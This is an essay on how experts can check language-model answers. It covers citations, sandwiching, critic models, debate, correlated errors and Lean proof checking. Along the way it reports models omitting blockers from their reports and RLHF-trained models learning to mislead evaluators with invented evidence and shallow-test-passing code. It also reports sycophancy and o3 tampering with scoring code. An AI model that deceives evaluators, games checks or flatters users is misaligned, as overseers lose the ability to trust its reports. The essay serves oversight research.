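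These differences matter to someone reading the answers. Suppose two models each answer 65 of 100 questions correctly. If one guesses on 59 percent of the rest, it gives about 21 wrong answers, so almost a quarter of its answers are wrong. If the other guesses on 4 percent, it gives one or two wrong answers, so only about one in 50 of its answers is wrong. An expert could reasonably leave most of the second model's answers unchecked. The test uses difficult questions, so both models would make fewer errors in everyday work. A low guessing rate isn't enough on its own. The lowest in an earlier ranking, 1 percent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably can answer far fewer questions correctly than the leading ones.

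A model doing a long task can also fail by leaving something out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". The *Royal Majesty*'s GPS receiver failed in much the same way. Instructions OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions, so this failure depends partly on how a company sets up the model. An expert who knows which files a job needs can also ask for a list of the ones the model opened.

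Making models fail visibly is less certain to help experts catch more errors. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding some of an aid's predictions reduced the harm but also led people to miss more real problems. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, as some radiologists seem to have done with a missing mark. A language model could reduce that risk by writing "I don't know" and listing the information that would settle the question.

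### Citations, second sources and practice

Citations should make a language model's answers easier to check. In the dermatology experiment, when most of the physicians who rated a question thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent otherwise, so it was sensible to trust a supported answer more.

When CORA was wrong, physicians who had started with the correct answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported CORA, but in only eight of 23 if they thought one did. The numbers are small, and the cause could partly run the other way, since physicians who already find an answer convincing may be more likely to see support for it. Still, the pattern fits the theory that an explanation protects people only if it lets them verify the answer. Confirming that a textbook links a rash to a certain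 disease doesn't establish that a particular patient has the disease.

The experiment required physicians to look at every citation and rate it. In ordinary work they may never open one, and no published study seems to have measured how often experts open citations. Software companies could easily find out, because their systems can record each click. The rate may well be low, since the Finnish accountants rarely opened their software's explanations.

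Showing how the model obtained its answer may help too. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compares a model that used outside tools in a way physicians could verify with one that only reasoned in text. Physicians were better at trusting right outputs and distrusting wrong ones when they could see the tools in use. However, the study measured which outputs physicians said they would rely on, and people don't always act as they say they will.

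The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had independent sources, their usual references, available throughout, but the wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. Experts also need to know which sources are independent. Asking the same model again is quick and exposes errors that vary between attempts. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly every time, repeats the same wrong answer on five, and gives a different wrong answer each time on the other five. Asking twice and keeping only the answers that agree reduces the error rate from 10 percent to about 5, and asking ten more times doesn't reduce it further. Checking against a different company's model may remove some of the remaining errors, but that model has probably learned from much of the same text.

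Laboratory results and measurements don't depend on the text any model has processed. Neither does testing a program by running it, provided the programmer decides what the correct output should be. If the model writes both the program and the tests, one misunderstanding can make both wrong in the same way. The case for these checks rests on how the errors arise, and experiments with language models have yet to measure how many errors they would catch.

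Organisations may find it hard to make experts do some of their work unaided. In two of their pilot studies, Shen and Tamkin explicitly warned some programmers not to use AI, but 35 percent used it anyway in the first and about 25 percent in the second. The researchers solved the problem by switching recruitment platforms and checking screen recordings, but few professionals would accept such monitoring from an employer. They might more readily accept an assistant that explains concepts but won't write the code. The seven programmers who used their assistant only for explanations scored nearly as well as those who had no assistant.

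No study seems to have compared established experts' unaided work before and after years of using language models. If skills do fade, language models could cause a broader loss than older aids did. The Finnish software took over one accounting task, and a firm could have maintained that skill with a few hours' practice a month. A doctor who uses a model for 20 different tasks and works without it for one eight-hour day a month would have 24 minutes to practice each. That day would be better spent on the tasks where a wrong answer does the most harm and only the doctor's own knowledge would expose it.

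## What can experts check when the model knows more than they do?

Unaided practice can maintain a skill, but it can't supply knowledge the expert never had. Users of the older aids could in principle have redone the work themselves. A radiologist could search the film again, a ship's officer could take a bearing, and an accountant could calculate the depreciation by hand. When a language model's answer depends on knowledge its user lacks, the user may be able to do almost none of the work without the model.

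When the model knows more than the expert, the usual measure stops working, because an aid would count as preserving error detection even if nobody could catch its errors with or without it. Here it matters whether anything can raise the catch rate above what people manage alone. Rereading the answer won't, because the chance that a check reveals an error (*d* in the inequality *p*·*d*·*H* > *c*) is near zero for a reader who can't follow the subject. Bainbridge raised the same problem about plant operators in 1983.

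### Supervision by people who know less

To measure a catch rate, someone has to know which answers are wrong. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a kind of experiment now known as sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts supervise the model, using any help they like except an expert's. Experts then score the result. If it is as good as the experts could have achieved themselves, the method of supervision has worked.

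In a simple 2022 experiment, Samuel Bowman and colleagues had participants answer exam questions from many fields, and questions about long texts they had little time to read, while chatting with a language model that often made mistakes. The participants did better than the model alone and better than people working without it.

Sandwiching can't directly test the supervision of a model that outperforms every expert, because nobody could score the result. Researchers have to assume that whatever helps a layperson supervise a model with a specialist's knowledge will also help a specialist supervise a more capable model.

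### When training rewards convincing answers

Companies often have people rate or compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce answers that score well. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the raters can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, the training rewards both.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affected people's ability to catch models' errors, using models that are now old. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge either an answer to a question about a long passage or a short computer program. After RLHF, the models' work was correct no more often, but evaluators approved more of it. The share of wrong answers they caught fell by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. The researchers had not set out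 to make the models deceptive, but some models learned to invent evidence, and some wrote programs that passed the simple tests an evaluator might try but failed more thorough ones.

Because the researchers had the answers, they could then try a perfect reward, given only if a model's answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness rose, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the explanations were unconvincing, and evaluators tended to answer that they were unsure. This is safer than being wrongly convinced, but an unsure evaluator still can't make much use of a right answer.

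Earlier in 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI had found the same conflict on primary-school maths problems. Training a model only to be correct made its solutions harder for people to check in a limited time. The solutions became easier to check when the model was also trained to write solutions that a much smaller model would rate as correct, while the smaller model was trained to spot wrong ones. This method made the larger model somewhat less accurate than training for correctness alone, and it required problems with known answers.

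Approval also misled OpenAI in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. The new version did well in automatic tests, and users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and users' approval.

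### Critics that find more bugs and also invent some

People who can't find a model's errors may still recognise them when another model points them out. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to critique computer code. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded where they were, so the researchers could check which ones were found. CriticGPT found roughly 85 percent of these bugs, while people paid to review the code found about 25 percent.

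CriticGPT also flagged trivial issues and bugs that did not exist. People working with it wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent problems than CriticGPT alone. People therefore contributed mostly by rejecting false alarms, which takes knowledge of programming.

Suppose 20 of 100 programs contain a serious bug, and a critic flags 17 of those and 16 of the 80 sound ones. A programmer who can test each complaint will catch 17 bugs and reject no sound programs. About half of the 33 complaints are false, so a programmer who can't test them can either guess which ones are right or reject all 33 programs, including the 16 sound ones.

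In December 2025, OpenAI described a later code reviewer that it had tuned to raise fewer false alarms, even though this meant missing some bugs, because engineers ignore a reviewer that is often wrong. OpenAI's engineers changed their code after a little over half of the reviewer's comments. They could check a comment by running the code, whereas the clinical officers in Nairobi, whose critic also reduced their errors, had no similarly quick way to check a diagnosis.

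### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks an answer. Supporters of the method hope that exposing a false argument is easier than inventing one that survives rebuttal.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about short stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could read the stories and quote passages that software confirmed were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate and 60 percent of the time with no help. Selecting for more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, the opposite of what Wen and colleagues found for single answers. The likely reason is that in a debate, someone has the job of attacking the wrong answer.

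Part of that 28-point gain must come simply from seeing quotations. A fairer comparison is with a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. In a 2023 experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues, in which people were the debaters, judges were right 84 percent of the time after debates and 74 percent after hearing such an adviser. Two earlier experiments by Alicia Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from short written arguments for each side.

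Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a wider range of tasks in 2024, with weaker models as the judges. Debate beat the single adviser on all of them. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information but was less capable, on mathematics or logic for example, the results were mixed. That is discouraging, because an expert supervising a very strong model will often be in the second position, able to see everything in a patient's file but not what follows from it.

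A 2025 experiment by Salman Rahman and colleagues comes closer to an unresolved dispute. People judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and were about 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate after two models debated than after one model gave advice. However, scientists already knew which of the claims were true.

Debate also has a weakness that better judges wouldn't remove. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, reported that people debating physics problems could build a long argument for a wrong answer in which their opponent, who knew the conclusion was false, could not find the faulty step. A judge can't side with the opponent in such cases, because then a sound argument that is too long to check would also lose.

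### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Critics and debaters are useful checks only if they make mistakes on different questions from the model they check. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found the same trend that year, and also that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

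This overlap matters most to someone who accepts whatever two models agree on. Suppose each model is right on 90 of 100 questions. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about one question. With three equally likely wrong answers to each question, they would choose the same one a third of the time, so only about one agreed answer in 250 would be wrong. But suppose the second model fails on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and they choose the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those. They then agree on 85 right answers and three wrong ones, so about one agreed answer in 29 is wrong. The user sees the same agreement in both cases, much as the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot agreed with a receiver that shared its inputs.

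Giving the second model different evidence should reduce the number of mistakes it shares with the first. A hospital could have one model read the doctor's notes and the other read only the laboratory results. This would not remove mistakes that both models learned from the same textbooks.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can check a proof without relying on the reader's ability or another model's opinion by writing it in a formal language. This breaks the argument into steps so small that a simple program can confirm that each one follows from the last. The aim, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a running report on AI and mathematics, is to "remove expertise and persuasion from the picture". Because the program checks every step, it catches flaws even in a long argument.

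The most popular language for this is Lean, introduced in 2013. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) attributes Lean's appeal to a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally check every result they rely on. Writing a formal proof used to take people years, but AI models can now do much of the work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its models had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. By November they could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine.

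OpenAI provided a large test of the method on 6 October 2026, when it posted 722 papers that an unreleased model had written on 372 mathematical problems. Few of these papers could have had an expert reader who already knew the answer. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used.

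About 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London. So no proof checker had let this error through. OpenAI had also warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) repeats this warning above a list of the papers.

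On their own, the withdrawals are weak evidence for the value of Lean. A single error led to all three, and more than half of the collection had no Lean code, so the error was more likely than not to fall there by chance. The much stronger argument is that a sign error makes a step invalid, and a proof checker rejects invalid steps. An engineer's hand calculation of the load on a wall provides the same kind of check on a small scale, because the load has to balance however complicated the original analysis was.

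### What the proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to decide whether that statement is the one the mathematicians meant. Xena gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version that allows any natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

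Anyone who tried to prove the statement would notice that mistake. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If the author accidentally added a condition that no number could meet, such as *n* being both above 3 and below 2, Lean would accept a very short proof of a theorem that applied to no numbers.

Checking a statement can be far easier than checking its proof, but how much easier depends on how many new definitions the statement needs. People have already carefully checked the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main library. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives an example of a short statement from the OpenAI papers. The statement rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spread out, in part of the region where they might lie. The other examples in the table come from Xena and Quanta Magazine.

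| Result | What a person has to read to check the statement | Length of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Two or three lines | 13 million lines of Lean |
| Zeta function result | Nine lines | 199-page paper |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions | Tens of thousands of pages in the original literature |
| Hodge conjecture | More than 10,000 lines | Statement only |

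In the first two cases, a mathematician who knows Lean can check the statement in minutes without understanding the proof. In the third, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions. He thought the proof itself was the best evidence that they were correct. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of algebra, and if an entry were wrong, the theorem would probably be false and impossible to prove.

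People can also overlook what the code leaves out. Xena reports that about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw the Lean code could easily assume that a computer had checked the main theorem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November Buzzard wrote that many of the papers still needed this check, though he had no reason to expect any to fail.

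A mismatch can also occur in the middle of a proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with the Lean code that accompanies it. In one lemma, an intermediate result, the code proves a weaker statement than the written proof does, one that often requires stricter limits on how fast certain functions change. This doesn't undermine the final theorem if its Lean statement is right, because Lean has checked a complete proof of it. But a mathematician who used the written lemma in new work because "the proof is checked in Lean" would be relying on a claim no computer had checked.

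Better displays can make these comparisons easier. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that lists each condition of the Lean theorem beside the assumption it represents in the source paper, and marks conditions that the source paper never states. The source paper's author can then compare them without reading the Lean proof, which in one example ran to about 26,000 lines. On a paper about neural causal models, the tool proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired. The comparison still requires someone who knows what the theorem was supposed to mean. If a model invented both the theorem and the proof, the reader has to work out the intended meaning from the model's own description.

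### Bugs in the checker

Lean relies on a small program called the kernel to accept or reject each proof, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in it. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that some people began to worry that a model might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, though he had not seen a model do this without being asked. The worry is still reasonable, because models have cheated on other automatic checks. In June 2025 the evaluator METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30 percent of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring code.

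Lean's developers responded by adding separately written kernels. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains the reasoning in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). One new kernel, con-leche, comes with a mathematical proof that its checking method is consistent. Another, con-ron, uses the same method in a different programming language, so a fault in the software that runs one is very unlikely to affect the other. When Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to help check it.

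These kernels independently check the steps of a proof. If the theorem is stated wrongly, none of them can catch it, because they all receive the same statement. Running them can also require a powerful computer. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he could confirm that it worked only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

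### Judging research proposals

Most professional work has nothing like a proof checker. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton used a benchmark called *TASTE* to test whether language models could judge proposals for AI safety research. Each model chose the better of two proposals, and the researchers compared its choices with experts' labels on 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts 60 percent of the time, while the researchers estimated that a human would match them 77 percent of the time.

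If each pair counted once, 60 percent is about 55 pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 25. Since this was the best of several models, its small lead over guessing could be luck. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. There were too few pairs to establish that the newer models are worse judges, but the results show no sign of improvement.

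The test has a more basic limit when a model may know more than the experts, because the labels are expert opinions. The 77 percent figure suggests that experts often disagree with each other. If a model preferred a proposal because it had noticed something they had missed, the test would count its choice as an error. The same score could therefore result from poor judgement or very good judgement. The evidence so far favours poor judgement, since a model with better judgement than the experts should still agree with them on the easy pairs.

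To tell the two apart, researchers could carry out both proposals in some of the pairs and compare the results. That might take months for each pair, and people would still have to judge which result was more valuable. A reviewer can check parts of a proposal separately, by rerunning an earlier experiment it relies on or confirming that a cited paper contains the claimed finding. But the reviewer still has to judge whether the question is worth a year of someone's work, and training on human approval rewards models for writing a good case that it is.
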